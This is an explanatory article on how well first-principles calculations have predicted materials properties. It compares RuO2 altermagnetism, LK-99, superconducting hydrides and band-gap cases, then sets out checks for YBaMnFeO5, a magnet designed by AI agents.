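### How RuO2 became a model magnet

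For decades, most physicists regarded RuO2 as a metal without magnetic order. In *Itinerant Antiferromagnetism in RuO2* (2016), Berlijn, Snijders and colleagues applied a U term to ruthenium's d electrons and found that neighboring magnetic moments should point in opposite directions. This state was 72 meV per ruthenium atom lower in energy than the nonmagnetic one at U = 2 eV. The team then tested for the order with neutrons, which scatter from magnetic moments as well as nuclei, and found a weak reflection at an angle where the nonmagnetic crystal should give none. Its magnetic part implied a moment of about 0.05 Bohr magnetons per ruthenium atom (one Bohr magneton is roughly the moment of a single electron). An X-ray study, *Anomalous Antiferromagnetism in Metallic RuO2 Determined by Resonant X-ray Scattering* (2018), also reported magnetic order.

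Šmejkal, González-Hernández and colleagues (2019), in *Crystal Hall effect in collinear antiferromagnets*, predicted that RuO2 would deflect an electric current sideways, as a ferromagnet does, even though its magnetic moments cancel. The effect would arise because the oxygen atoms around the two opposite moments are oriented differently, which gives electrons with opposite spins different energies. RuO2 became a leading example of altermagnets, which engineers want for memory devices because they produce almost no stray magnetic field.

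Šmejkal's team set U to about 2 eV, which they said best matched the measured moments. But their calculated moment was 1.17 Bohr magnetons, more than 20 times the value measured with neutrons. Berlijn's team had noticed a similar mismatch and attributed it to fluctuations that DFT leaves out, a common explanation for metallic antiferromagnets.

### What muons and neutrons showed

Hiraishi, Okabe and colleagues (2024), in *Nonmagnetic Ground State in RuO2 Revealed by Muon Spin Rotation*, tested the claim with muons, short-lived particles that come to rest between the atoms of a crystal. A muon's spin rotates in any local magnetic field, and the positron it emits when it decays tends to fly off in the direction of the spin. Moments of 0.05 Bohr magnetons would have rotated the spins about 840,000 times a second, which the detectors could easily have recorded. The team saw no such rotation between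 5 and 400 K. They also calculated where muons stop in the crystal, to rule out that they had stopped where the fields of opposite moments cancel. The largest moment consistent with their data is 0.00048 Bohr magnetons.

Keßler, Garcia-Gassull and colleagues (2024), in *Absence of magnetic order in RuO2*, lowered the limit to 0.00014 and attributed the neutron signal to double scattering, in which neutrons scatter twice inside the crystal. The supposedly magnetic reflection appeared within minutes at one scattering angle but did not appear in ten hours at another. Double scattering can produce a false reflection that disappears when the angle changes, but a real magnetic reflection would not disappear this way. Berlijn's team had ruled out double scattering because the reflection changed with temperature differently from an ordinary one. Measuring it at a second neutron wavelength would have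 been a better test.

In *Is ruthenium dioxide altermagnet?*, Tsirlin, Uykur and Janson (2025) instead attribute the X-ray signal to an uneven distribution of charge in the crystal. *Absence of magnetic order and magnetic fluctuations in RuO2* (2025) reports no magnetic order or fluctuations down to 3.3 K. Mavani, He and Tsymbal (2026), in *Conditions for Altermagnetism in RuO2*, list 14 sets of bulk results that favor a nonmagnetic state and three that favor magnetic order. Two of the three are the neutron and X-ray signals above, and the third was inconclusive.

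### How the predicted moment depends on U

Smolyanyuk, Mazin and colleagues (2023), in *Fragility of the magnetic order in the prototypical altermagnet RuO2*, had already raised the alarm by varying U. A rough rule, the Stoner criterion, shows why U matters so much. A metal becomes ferromagnetic when I × N exceeds 1, where I is the strength of exchange between electrons and N is the number of levels per eV, for each spin, at the top of the filled levels. For RuO2, I is about 0.5 eV and N about 0.7 per eV, so the product is only 0.35. Adding U raises I:

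effective I = I + (U − J) / n

Here n is the number of orbitals that supply the levels at the top. With U − J = 1.4 eV and n = 1, the effective I is 1.9 eV and the product is 1.33, so the metal becomes magnetic. With n = 2 the product is 0.84, and the metal stays nonmagnetic. The rule describes parallel moments, so it is only a rough guide to RuO2, but it shows that U can create magnetism that the underlying functional does not predict.

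The table gives the calculated moments for bulk RuO2. Some of the studies quote U and others U − J.

| U or U − J (eV) | Calculated moment (Bohr magnetons per ruthenium atom) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Smolyanyuk and colleagues |
| 1.06 to 1.23 | Magnetic state exists, but the nonmagnetic one is lower in energy | Smolyanyuk and colleagues |
| 1.3 | 0.66 | Smolyanyuk and colleagues |
| 1.4 | 0.78 | Smolyanyuk and colleagues |
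| 1.4 | 0.87 | Keßler and colleagues |
| 2 | 1.17 | Šmejkal and colleagues |
| 4 | Magnetic insulator with a gap of about 0.5 eV | Berlijn and colleagues |
| Measured | At most 0.00014 | Keßler and colleagues |

The calculated moment jumps from zero to about 0.5 Bohr magnetons, so no U gives the perfect crystal the small moment that neutron measurements seemed to show. The result also depends on the starting point. When Smolyanyuk's team raised U in steps, starting each run from the previous one, the calculation stayed nonmagnetic throughout. When they lowered U from a magnetic start, it stayed magnetic down to 1.06 eV. They consider a U above 1 eV too large for RuO2, because estimates for related ruthenium insulators are only 1 to 2 eV and the mobile electrons in a metal weaken the repulsion further.

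The two earlier teams had also varied U. Berlijn's team found the magnetic order at 1.2 eV and above, and Šmejkal's team found it in a metallic crystal at roughly 1 to 3 eV. Both teams considered values in this range realistic, so their scans gave them no reason to doubt the magnetism. Testing the chosen U against properties other than magnetism is more revealing. Tsirlin's team points out that DFT without U reproduces the measured photoemission and optical spectra of RuO2 very well, while U = 4 eV makes this good metal an insulator in the calculation. Berlijn's team also found the magnetic state with hybrid functionals, but these are too closely related to PBE+U to count as independent support.

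### The dispute over thin films

Thin films may behave differently, because a film stretches or shrinks to match the crystal it grows on. On one face of titanium dioxide, RuO2 shrinks by 4.7% in one direction and stretches by 2.3% in another. Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Altermagnetic Polar Metallic phase in Ultra-Thin Epitaxially Strained RuO2 Films*, shone a laser on such films and analyzed the light returned at twice the laser's frequency, a signal that depends on magnetic symmetry. They saw signs of a magnetic transition near 500 K in fully strained films up to 4 nm thick, but not in a 17 nm film or a bulk crystal. Their DFT calculations predicted magnetic order in the strained film even without U.

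Thicker films look mostly nonmagnetic. Keßler's team put the moment in an 11 nm film at no more than 0.00075 Bohr magnetons. This is compatible with the result for ultrathin films, because Jeong's films began to lose their strain at about 6 nm. In *Surface-Localized Magnetic Order in RuO2 Thin Films Revealed by Low-Energy Muon Probes*, Akashdeep, Krishnia and colleagues (2025) studied films 30 and 33 nm thick. They found patchy magnetism, possibly caused by surface defects, in about 8.5% of the volume of the top 10 nm and no long-range order deeper down.

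Mavani's team calculated 15 combinations of film and substrate without U, and six came out magnetic. In those six, the magnetic state was lower in energy by 0.05 to 19 meV per formula unit, a small margin for a functional that tends to exaggerate magnetism in metals. The results also match experiments poorly. For one orientation on aluminum oxide, for example, the calculation gives no magnetism, but every experiment they list for that combination supports magnetism. They suggest that the real film is unevenly strained, since matching the substrate perfectly would require compressing the film by 11.8% in one direction.

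Defects are the other leading explanation. Smolyanyuk's team proposed that missing ruthenium atoms make some samples magnetic, based on simulations in which removing electrons from the crystal favored magnetism. Mavani's team also removed the atoms, which those simulations had left in place, and found that the resulting distortion can weaken the magnetism.

Liang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving the Magnetic Ground-State Controversy in RuO2*, fitted a model to 215 DFT calculations and concluded that the magnetic and nonmagnetic states are almost equal in energy, so defects determine which one occurs. They may be right, but the model's average error of 14 meV per atom (42 meV per formula unit) is larger than any of the energy differences that Mavani's team found.

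By late 2026, researchers had not settled whether thin films are altermagnetic. *Giant Room-Temperature Third-Order Electrical Transport in a Thin-Film Altermagnet Candidate* (2026) considers altermagnetism in thin films convincingly demonstrated, and argues that films with different defects are in effect different materials. Mavani's survey still finds mixed results for nominally similar films. Tsirlin's team recommends using several methods on the same film, including direct probes of its internal magnetic field. *Altermagnetism from the viewpoint of chemistry* (2026) advises caution about calculations whenever the energy difference is small and depends on the functional or U.

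### LK-99: an explanation for an effect that wasn't there

In July 2023, a Korean team announced that LK-99, a lead phosphate with copper in place of some of the lead, was a superconductor above room temperature at ordinary pressure. Theorists posted DFT calculations by the end of the month. *First-principles study on the electronic structure of Pb10-xCux(PO4)6O (x=0, 1)* (2023) found a half-filled flat band, a set of levels whose energies span less than 0.15 eV, and suggested a possible link to the reported superconductivity. *Origin of correlated isolated flat bands in copper-substituted lead phosphate apatite* (Griffin, 2023) reported similar bands using PBE+U. Flat bands put many electrons at nearly the same energy, which can strengthen the effects of their interactions, and some theories connect this with high-temperature superconductivity.

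These calculations found a feature that might favor superconductivity in an assumed crystal. They did not show that LK-99 had that crystal structure or that it would superconduct. Several checks, all of them possible without a sample, weakened even the limited result:

- **The copper site.** Copper can replace lead at two different positions. *Comment on "Origin of correlated isolated flat bands"* (2023) notes that Griffin had found no half-filled flat band for the lower-energy position.
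- **The symmetry.** Dessau (2023), in *Pb-apatite framework as a generator of novel flat-band CuO based physics*, found a metal with flat bands when the calculation imposed threefold symmetry, and noted that a less symmetric structure could open a gap. *Deciphering the Enigma of Cu-Doped Lead Apatite (LK-99)* (2023) found a gap for both copper positions once the symmetry broke.
- **The functional.** The comment on Griffin's paper repeated the calculation with an HSE hybrid functional. The half-filled band split into a full one and an empty one, which makes the compound an insulator.
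- **The kind of flat band.** *Pb9Cu(PO4)6(OH)2* (2023) explains that flat bands confined to single atoms work against superconductivity, because the electrons can't move. Strong repulsion between them would more likely produce ferromagnetism.

Copper sulfide, Cu2S, which the synthesis also produced, was a simpler explanation for the measurements. Its crystal structure changes at around 100 °C. *First order transition in Pb10-xCux(PO4)6O (0.9<x<1.1) containing Cu2S* (2023) reports that the resistivity of Cu2S drops by three to four orders of magnitude at this change, close to the temperature of the drop in LK-99. The drop came at temperatures 13 K apart on heating and cooling, which is typical of a structural change. In *The characteristics of LK-99 by Cu2S removal using ammonia solution* (2023), washing out the sulfide removed the drop. In *Replication and study of anomalies in LK-99* (2023),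 a sample without Cu2S was an excellent insulator, with a resistivity above 10¹¹ ohm-centimeters.

Calculations on a pure crystal could not have revealed an impurity. The Korean team could have found it by identifying every phase in the powder and measuring the resistivity of each one separately. The assumed structure also remains uncertain. *Postmortem analysis and possible rebirth of LK-99* (Panas, 2024) proposes that the copper sits in channels in the crystal rather than replacing lead.

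### Superconducting hydrides: predicted first, then made

Some hydrogen-rich metals superconduct at high temperatures under pressures above 100 GPa, about a million atmospheres. In 2017, two groups predicted almost simultaneously that LaH10 and YH10 would superconduct near room temperature, according to *Room Temperature Superconductivity* (2022). Nobody had made either compound yet. For LaH10, *Superconductor discovery in the emerging paradigm of Materials Informatics* (2025) gives predicted critical temperatures of about 288 K at 200 GPa from one group and 274 to 286 K at 210 GPa from the other.

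Experimenters soon made a lanthanum hydride with the predicted structure at 170 GPa. *High-TC Superconductivity in Hydrogen Clathrates Mediated by Coulomb Interactions* (2020) reports measured critical temperatures of about 250 K in one experiment and above 260 K in another, at pressures of 137 to 218 GPa. The predictions were therefore too high by roughly 15 to 40 K, or 5% to 15%, which is a small error for a compound that nobody had seen. One of the groups that had made the predictions also ran the second experiment, and *Road to Room-Temperature Superconductivity* (2019) describes both the prediction and the measurement.

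These calculations have an adjustable parameter too. In conventional superconductors, vibrations of the crystal pair up the electrons. DFT supplies the vibrations and the strength of their coupling to the electrons, λ, but researchers usually assume a value for the repulsion between electrons, μ*. Kruglov, Wrona and Akashi (2018), in *Superconductivity of LaH10 and LaH16 polyhydrides*, note that most studies use 0.1 to 0.15. In the standard McMillan formula, the critical temperature is proportional to:

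exp[ −1.04 (1 + λ) / (λ − μ*(1 + 0.62λ)) ]

For LaH10 at 210 GPa, the electron-phonon coupling λ is 3.41. Raising the Coulomb pseudopotential μ* from 0.1 to 0.15 lowers the exponential factor in the Allen-Dynes formula from 0.228 to 0.210, which reduces the predicted critical temperature by about 20 K. No value of μ* in the usual range removes the predicted superconductivity, whereas changing the Hubbard U by a fraction of an eV creates or removes the predicted magnetism of RuO2.

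The predictions about stability were less reliable. One of the 2017 calculations had found LaH10 dynamically unstable at 170 GPa, the pressure at which experimenters made it. Hydrogen atoms are so light that their zero-point motion, which such calculations usually leave out, can stabilize a structure. YH10 had an even higher predicted critical temperature, 305 to 326 K at 250 GPa. But *Tuning Chemical Precompression* (2021) reports that attempts to make YH10 had produced only YH6 and YH9, so that temperature remained untested.

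### Band gaps that agreed and one that didn't

*A Map of the Zintl AM2Pn2 Compounds* (2025) reports band gaps for a family of semiconductors, calculated using HSE with spin–orbit coupling. It also includes what the researchers believe are the first measurements for two of the compounds, CaCd2P2 and SrCd2P2. The measured optical gaps agreed well with the calculated ones, which were slightly too small because the structures were relaxed with PBE, which gets the lattice constants slightly wrong. For another compound in the family, the measured gap of 0.73 eV closely matched the calculation. These are favorable cases because the structures are known and the d shells are full, so the researchers didn't have to choose a Hubbard U. The calculations and measurements appeared in the same paper, which makes them a weaker test than a gap published before it was measured.

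Earlier calculations had predicted a band gap of about 1 eV for the selenide Ag3AuSe2, but Won, Kim and colleagues (2022) grew crystals and measured about 0.3 eV (*Transport and optical properties of the chiral semiconductor Ag3AuSe2*). In their own calculations, the measured value fell between the gaps from a simple functional and a hybrid functional, so reporting both would have given a range that included it. They also found that the gap depends on how silver and gold are arranged, so the measured value may partly reflect disorder between the two.

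### What separates the cases

Knowing the structure in advance helped less than expected. The prediction for RuO2 failed even though its structure was among the best known, while theorists predicted the critical temperature of LaH10 when its structure was known only from calculations. The structure matters most when the property depends on a detail that nobody has measured, such as the position of copper in LK-99 or the arrangement of silver and gold in Ag3AuSe2.

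The cases differ more clearly in how much the prediction depends on adjustable choices in the calculation. A reasonable change in method shifts the predicted value for LaH10 and the cadmium phosphides, but for RuO2 and LK-99 it determines whether the calculation predicts the property at all. Anyone announcing a predicted property can check this before a sample exists.

It also matters whether the calculation came before the measurement, because a later calculation can be steered toward explaining the result, as with LK-99. But predicting first is not enough. Berlijn's team calculated the magnetic order of RuO2 before looking for it, then accepted a faint signal in the expected place, although the measured moment was far smaller than calculated. For LaH10, by contrast, the resistance fell sharply, and separate experiments found critical temperatures close to the predicted value.

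## The checks applied to an agent-designed magnet, YBaMnFeO5

No laboratory is known to have made YBaMnFeO5, the magnet that Vals AI announced in October 2026, so physicists have no known samples to test, as they had with RuO2 and LK-99. For now, a reader can only check the calculations behind the prediction and compare the compound with chemically similar ones.

### What Vals AI announced

Geby Jaff of Vals AI directed a team of agents built on the language model Claude Opus 5.5 to find a memory material that stores information in electron spins, which point up or down and give electrons their magnetic moments. A ferromagnet, such as a fridge magnet, sorts electrons by spin, so the energy levels next to its band gap all have the same spin, but its stray field disturbs nearby components. An ordinary antiferromagnet has no stray field but doesn't sort electrons by spin. Vals AI wanted a semiconductor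 with both advantages and proposed two, YBaMnFeO5 and a compound that chemists first made in 1999.

The agents used PBE+U and then HSE06. The 2.35 eV gap and the spin window both come from HSE06. The spin window is the energy range at the edge of the gap in which every level has the same spin. The wider it is compared with the thermal energy at room temperature, about 26 meV, the better the electrons stay sorted by spin. Vals AI released the calculations and code with a list of known caveats. According to Actu Alt Plus' *Semi-conducteurs magnétiques* (2026), the company acknowledges that no laboratory measurement confirms the properties it was looking for.

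### Why the moments should cancel

YBaMnFeO5 is meant to be a Luttinger-compensated magnet. In such a magnet, the up and down moments cancel exactly, although no symmetry of the crystal turns the up atoms into the down atoms. The cancellation follows from counting electrons:

net spin moment = (number of spin-up electrons) − (number of spin-down electrons)

Each unit cell contains a whole number of electrons. If the crystal has a gap, every band is either full or empty, so the numbers of spin-up and spin-down electrons per cell are also whole, and so is their difference. A net moment close to zero must therefore be exactly zero. *Two-dimensional fully-compensated Ferrimagnetism* (2025) adds that a gap for only one of the spins is enough to make the moment whole. Vals AI notes that the rule holds strictly only for a perfect crystal near absolute zero, and that heat and spin–orbit coupling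 can leave a slight imbalance.

The electrons' orbital motion must not add a moment of its own either. For high-spin atoms, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *Luttinger compensated bipolarized magnetic semiconductor* that it adds none when the atom has 2, 5 or 7 d electrons and four neighbors, or 3, 5 or 8 d electrons and six neighbors. Five d electrons work in any surroundings, because each of the five d orbitals then holds one electron.

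Yttrium has a charge of +3, barium +2 and each oxygen −2, so manganese and iron must together supply the rest:

3 + 2 + (Mn + Fe) − 5 × 2 = 0, so Mn + Fe = +5

Mn2+ and Fe3+ have a combined charge of +5. Each has five d electrons and a moment of 5 Bohr magnetons, so their moments cancel if they point in opposite directions.

Such a design could come from the known compound YBaMn2O5, which contains equal numbers of Mn2+ and Mn3+. Their opposing moments of 5 and 4 Bohr magnetons leave a net moment of 1 Bohr magneton per formula unit. Replacing Mn3+ with Fe3+ removes this net moment.

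A zero moment in the calculation doesn't confirm these charges, because Mn3+ and Fe2+ also add up to +5 and their moments of 4 and 4 also cancel, although their partly filled orbitals could add an orbital moment. The moments on the individual atoms are more informative. *Unconventional compensated magnetic material LaMn2SbO6* (2025) calculates 4.6 Bohr magnetons for Mn2+, so a manganese moment well below 4 in the released files would suggest the wrong charge. Bond lengths also help distinguish the charges. According to *Spin, charge and orbital ordering in ferrimagnetic insulator YBaMn2O5*, the bonds within the metal–oxygen layers are 2.09 ångströms for Mn2+ and 1.91 for Mn3+. The relaxed YBaMnFeO5 should show a similar difference between manganese and iron.

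### Checking the runs, U and the gap

The first check is to recalculate the final structure with tighter settings, which the released files make possible. The checker should then try other magnetic orders. If YBaMnFeO5 has the same arrangement as YBaMn2O5, its repeating cell has 18 atoms, four of them magnetic. Their moments can point up or down in eight distinct ways, some of them equivalent by symmetry, and a larger cell allows more. The compensated order must have the lowest energy with both PBE+U and HSE06.

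A published prediction of this kind can leave out half of the checks. For two earlier candidates, Mn(CN)2 and Co(CN)2, Guo and colleagues compared parallel with alternating moments over a range of U and found that the alternating order always had the lower energy. They also found no imaginary phonon modes. But they reported each band gap only at U = 4 eV and did not calculate hull distances.

The choice of U could strongly affect the calculated gap of YBaMnFeO5. Mn2+ gives up an electron more easily than Fe3+, and Fe3+ accepts one more easily, so the highest filled levels are probably manganese d levels, possibly mixed with oxygen levels, and the lowest empty levels are probably iron d levels. If both sets of levels are d levels, the PBE+U gap grows by roughly 1 eV for each 1 eV increase in U. Scanning U separately for manganese and iron would show whether this is right.

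HSE06 has no U, but its typical error for transition-metal oxides is 25%, so a calculated gap of 2.35 eV means a gap of about 1.8 to 2.9 eV. That is enough to call the compound a semiconductor, as long as the structure and magnetic order are right. The spin window, the distance between the edge of the gap and the nearest level of the opposite spin, is more sensitive to the choice of functional. If those two levels belong to different elements, changing the functional shifts them by different amounts, and the window can widen or close while the gap hardly changes. A window of several tenths of an eV would probably remain, but one of 0.1 eV might not.

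A self-consistent GW calculation would test both numbers without relying on HSE06's fixed mixture. But an 18-atom cell takes about 81 times as long to compute as a six-atom cell, the largest size that Großmann and colleagues allowed for most of their GW runs.

The announcement's title also makes a room-temperature claim, which depends on how strongly neighboring magnetic moments couple. *Evaluating SCAN and r2SCAN meta-GGA functionals for predicting transition temperatures* (2025) reports that PBE-type functionals tend to overestimate this coupling in antiferromagnets, and that adding U tends to make it too weak. PBE+U may therefore underestimate the ordering temperature, which would favor the claim, but the result still depends on U. A simulation of LaMn2SbO6 with U = 3.8 eV gives 49 K, close to the measured 48 K, but a new compound has no measurement to compare with.

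Known compounds related to YBaMnFeO5 are better evidence. YBaMn2O5 orders magnetically only below 166 K, according to Beales, Mölgg and colleagues (1997), but YBaFe2O5 stays ordered above room temperature. Chemists have also made LaBaFeMnO5, the lanthanum version of the proposed magnet, and its iron moments are antiferromagnetically ordered at 300 K. Magnetic order at room temperature is therefore plausible for YBaMnFeO5.

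### Competing oxides, oxygen and phonons

At least two decomposition reactions belong in the stability check:

2 YBaMnFeO5 → YBaMn2O5 + YBaFe2O5

YBaMnFeO5 → YFeO3 + BaO + MnO

Neither reaction releases a gas, so the oxygen correction cancels. In the second reaction the metals also keep their charges, which makes its energy fairly reliable. The first reaction turns half of the Mn2+ into Mn3+ and half of the Fe3+ into Fe2+, so an unsuitable U for either metal distorts the result. Mn3+ readily takes an electron from Fe2+, which favors the mixed compound, but a calculation is needed to find out by how much.

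A third competitor, which chemists have already made, contains the same five elements and has the approximate formula Y1.175Ba1.825Fe2MnO8. Its structure is related but has a longer repeat, and it forms only in a narrow range of compositions. Yttrium and barium share positions in this compound, and databases of ordered crystals aren't designed to represent such mixing, so a hull built from databases could leave it out.

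A hull distance also doesn't cover reactions with oxygen from the air. Karppinen, Okamoto and colleagues (2004) found that YBaMn2O5 readily takes up oxygen at low temperatures, turning into YBaMn2O6 (*Oxygen and Cation Ordered Perovskite, Ba2Y2Mn4O11*). In *An experimental and computational investigation of the oxygen storage properties* (2014), YBaFe2O5 also absorbed and released oxygen quickly. YBaMnFeO5 will almost certainly do the same, which would spoil the cancellation of its magnetic moments. Every extra oxygen atom removes two electrons, probably from Mn2+. At YBaMnFeO5.1, a fifth of the manganese would be Mn3+, and an ordered crystal would have a net moment of about 0.2 Bohr magnetons per formula unit. At YBaMnFeO6, with Mn4+ and Fe3+, the net moment would be 2 Bohr magnetons if their moments still pointed in opposite directions.

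Compounds related to YBaMnFeO5 exist, which is encouraging, but this doesn't replace a phonon calculation. The metal–oxygen units can tilt slightly differently in each compound, which can change the gap.

### Whether manganese and iron are ordered

Spin sorting requires manganese and iron to occupy separate positions. If all the manganese moments point up and all the iron moments point down, the highest filled levels, which are on manganese, are all spin-up. *Spin splitting without symmetry* (2026) argues that in magnets of this kind the arrangement of the two unequal sets of atoms separates the spins, and that no symmetry is involved.

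Some mixing of atoms leaves the separation between levels of opposite spin almost unchanged. In the magnetic metal GdCo5, these levels are about 1 eV apart because the gadolinium and cobalt electrons belong to different sets of positions. *Fully Compensated Lines in Ferrimagnets* (2026) reports almost the same calculated separation after nickel and iron replace part of the cobalt, since the new atoms occupy only cobalt positions. Exchanging manganese and iron in YBaMnFeO5 is different because it puts manganese on both the spin-up and spin-down positions.

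If a fraction x of the manganese sits on iron's positions, those atoms contribute spin-down levels at the same energy as the spin-up ones. The excess of one spin at the edge of the gap is then roughly:

spin polarization = (1 − x) − x = 1 − 2x

This simple estimate ignores that electrons spread over several atoms. The neutron diffraction line that reveals the order weakens as the square of the same factor.

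| Manganese on iron's positions | Spin polarization | Neutron line, compared with full order | Net moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 10% | 80% | 64% | 0 |
| 30% | 40% | 16% | 0 |
| 50% (random) | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The net moment stays at zero however much the manganese and iron atoms mix. Ions with five d electrons couple antiparallel through a shared oxygen regardless of element, so the up and down positions keep equal moments. A magnetometer would therefore measure the zero moment that Vals AI predicts even in a sample that has lost its spin sorting.

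The manganese and iron also have to be ordered in the right pattern. In YBaMn2O5, each Mn2+ has five Mn3+ neighbors, so the two alternate like a three-dimensional checkerboard. Neighboring magnetic moments alternate in the same way, so every Mn2+ moment points up. If manganese and iron instead formed separate layers, each layer would contain equal numbers of up and down moments, and the compound would be an ordinary antiferromagnet. The released structure file should show which pattern the agents assumed, and the checker should calculate the energy of the other.

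Some order is reasonable to expect because Mn2+ and Fe3+ differ in charge and size. Their standard radii with five oxygen neighbors are 0.75 and 0.58 ångströms. In related layered manganites with 2% of the manganese replaced by iron, the iron seems to prefer the Mn3+ positions, which is where the design places it.

YBaMn2O5 is weaker evidence than it looks, because its charges can order at low temperature by moving only electrons, whereas in YBaMnFeO5 atoms have to change places, which happens only at furnace temperatures. YBaCuFeO5 is a closer comparison because it combines Cu2+ with Fe3+. Its yttrium and barium are fully ordered, but the order of copper and iron depends on the preparation. *Magnetic properties of a highly ordered single crystal of the layered perovskite* (2021) reports about 90% order in a carefully grown crystal with a little added manganese, and three times as much disorder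 in a powder. If those figures mean that 10% and 30% of atoms are in the wrong positions, a similar YBaMnFeO5 powder would keep only about 40% of its spin polarization. Cu2+ (0.65 ångströms) is closer in size to Fe3+ than Mn2+ is, so manganese and iron may order better than copper and iron do.

In YBaCuFeO5, disorder also creates competing magnetic interactions that turn the moments into a spiral, and the temperature at which the spiral appears depends directly on the amount of disorder, according to *Magnetic properties of highly ordered single crystals with layered YBaCuFeO5 structure* (2023). Such a spiral is less likely in YBaMnFeO5 because all the neighboring pairs of moments prefer to be antiparallel.

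The preparation method could determine whether the manganese and iron mix. Heating the ingredients in air would produce Mn3+ or Mn4+. Mn3+ has the same radius as Fe3+, so the two would tend to mix. Removing the extra oxygen afterward at a low temperature would give the formula YBaMnFeO5 but leave the metals mixed. Karppinen and colleagues avoided excess oxygen from the start by making YBaMn2O5 in a sealed capsule with iron oxide (FeO), which absorbs oxygen. The same method would suit YBaMnFeO5.

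Ordinary X-ray diffraction is nearly useless for checking the result, because Mn2+ and Fe3+ have 23 electrons each. The only hint would come from the oxygen atoms, which shift slightly toward the smaller iron ions. Neutrons distinguish the metals easily, because their scattering lengths are −3.7 femtometers for manganese and +9.5 for iron. However, in a Luttinger-compensated magnet the moments follow the same pattern as the elements, so magnetic scattering falls on the same lines as the scattering that reveals chemical order and is about as strong. The measurement therefore has to take place above the magnetic ordering temperature, where the magnetic scattering on those lines disappears.

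### Whether the compound is new

Vals AI found no earlier synthesis of YBaMnFeO5 and no earlier proposal of it as this kind of magnet. A checker should repeat the search with the formula written in other ways, such as BaYFeMnO5, and with variable oxygen content, since papers on oxygen storage usually list these compounds that way.

Even if the search finds nothing, the structure and chemistry are familiar. The compound's composition is halfway between YBaMn2O5 and YBaFe2O5, and LaBaFeMnO5 differs from it only in having lanthanum instead of yttrium. Researchers have requested neutron time to find out whether the manganese and iron in LaBaFeMnO5 are ordered. If they are, LaBaFeMnO5 may also be a Luttinger-compensated magnet, and someone could test the idea on an existing material. The new parts of the claim are the composition and its predicted spin sorting, and a disordered sample would have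 the composition without the spin sorting.

### Experiments that would settle the claim

1. Calculate the energy cost of disordering the checkerboard of manganese and iron, which needs no laboratory. If it is well below 76 meV per metal atom, the compound will probably be disordered when made at 1,000 °C.
2. Make a powder in a sealed capsule with an oxygen absorber and run an X-ray scan. The scan shows whether the layered structure forms and which other phases are present. Heating part of the sample in oxygen then gives its oxygen content. Going from YBaMnFeO5 to YBaMnFeO6 adds 3.8% to the weight, so a smaller gain suggests that the sample had extra oxygen at the start, provided that it ends at O6.
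3. Measure a Mössbauer spectrum, which uses gamma rays absorbed by iron nuclei. It can distinguish Fe3+ from Fe2+ and show whether the iron moments are ordered at room temperature. This would test the charge balance and the temperature claim with a few grams of powder at most.
4. Measure the net moment and the light absorption. A moment clearly above zero points to extra oxygen or an impurity. The absorption edge tests the 2.35 eV gap only loosely, since d electrons may absorb light below it.
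5. Run neutron diffraction above the ordering temperature. This is the decisive test of the design. If the line from the checkerboard is missing, the sample is not the crystal that the agents simulated, and its gap and spin window don't apply.
6. Test the spin sorting itself. An ordered crystal should absorb left- and right-circularly polarized light differently, which an ordinary antiferromagnet doesn't do. The difference cancels if the crystal contains equal numbers of regions with up and down reversed, and a magnetic field can hardly align those regions when the net moment is zero.

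The first five steps would take an experienced solid-state chemistry group weeks or months, and most of the uncertainty lies in making the sample and in the neutron result.

### The compound from 1999

Actu Alt Plus identifies the second candidate as KV[Cr(CN)6], which stays magnetic up to 103 °C. Its charges balance with V2+ and Cr3+:

1 + 2 + 3 − 6 = 0

The chromium and vanadium ions each have three d electrons and six neighbors, so they meet Guo and colleagues' condition, and their moments of 3 Bohr magnetons can cancel. They are also less likely to swap places than manganese and iron, because chromium binds to the carbon end of each cyanide group and vanadium binds to the nitrogen end.

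This candidate, a cyanide containing vanadium, has passed the tests that are hardest for YBaMnFeO5, since it exists and its magnetic order survives above room temperature. Its gap and spin sorting remain unproven. Vanadium is the likely weak point, because V2+ oxidizes easily to V3+, which has only two d electrons and would upset the balance. Cyanides of this type also tend to contain water and missing cyanide groups that the ideal formula omits.

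The easiest test is therefore to make a fresh sample without exposing it to air and measure its composition, the charge of its vanadium and its net magnetic moment. If the results match the formula, an absorption spectrum would test the gap, and circularly polarized light would test the spin sorting.
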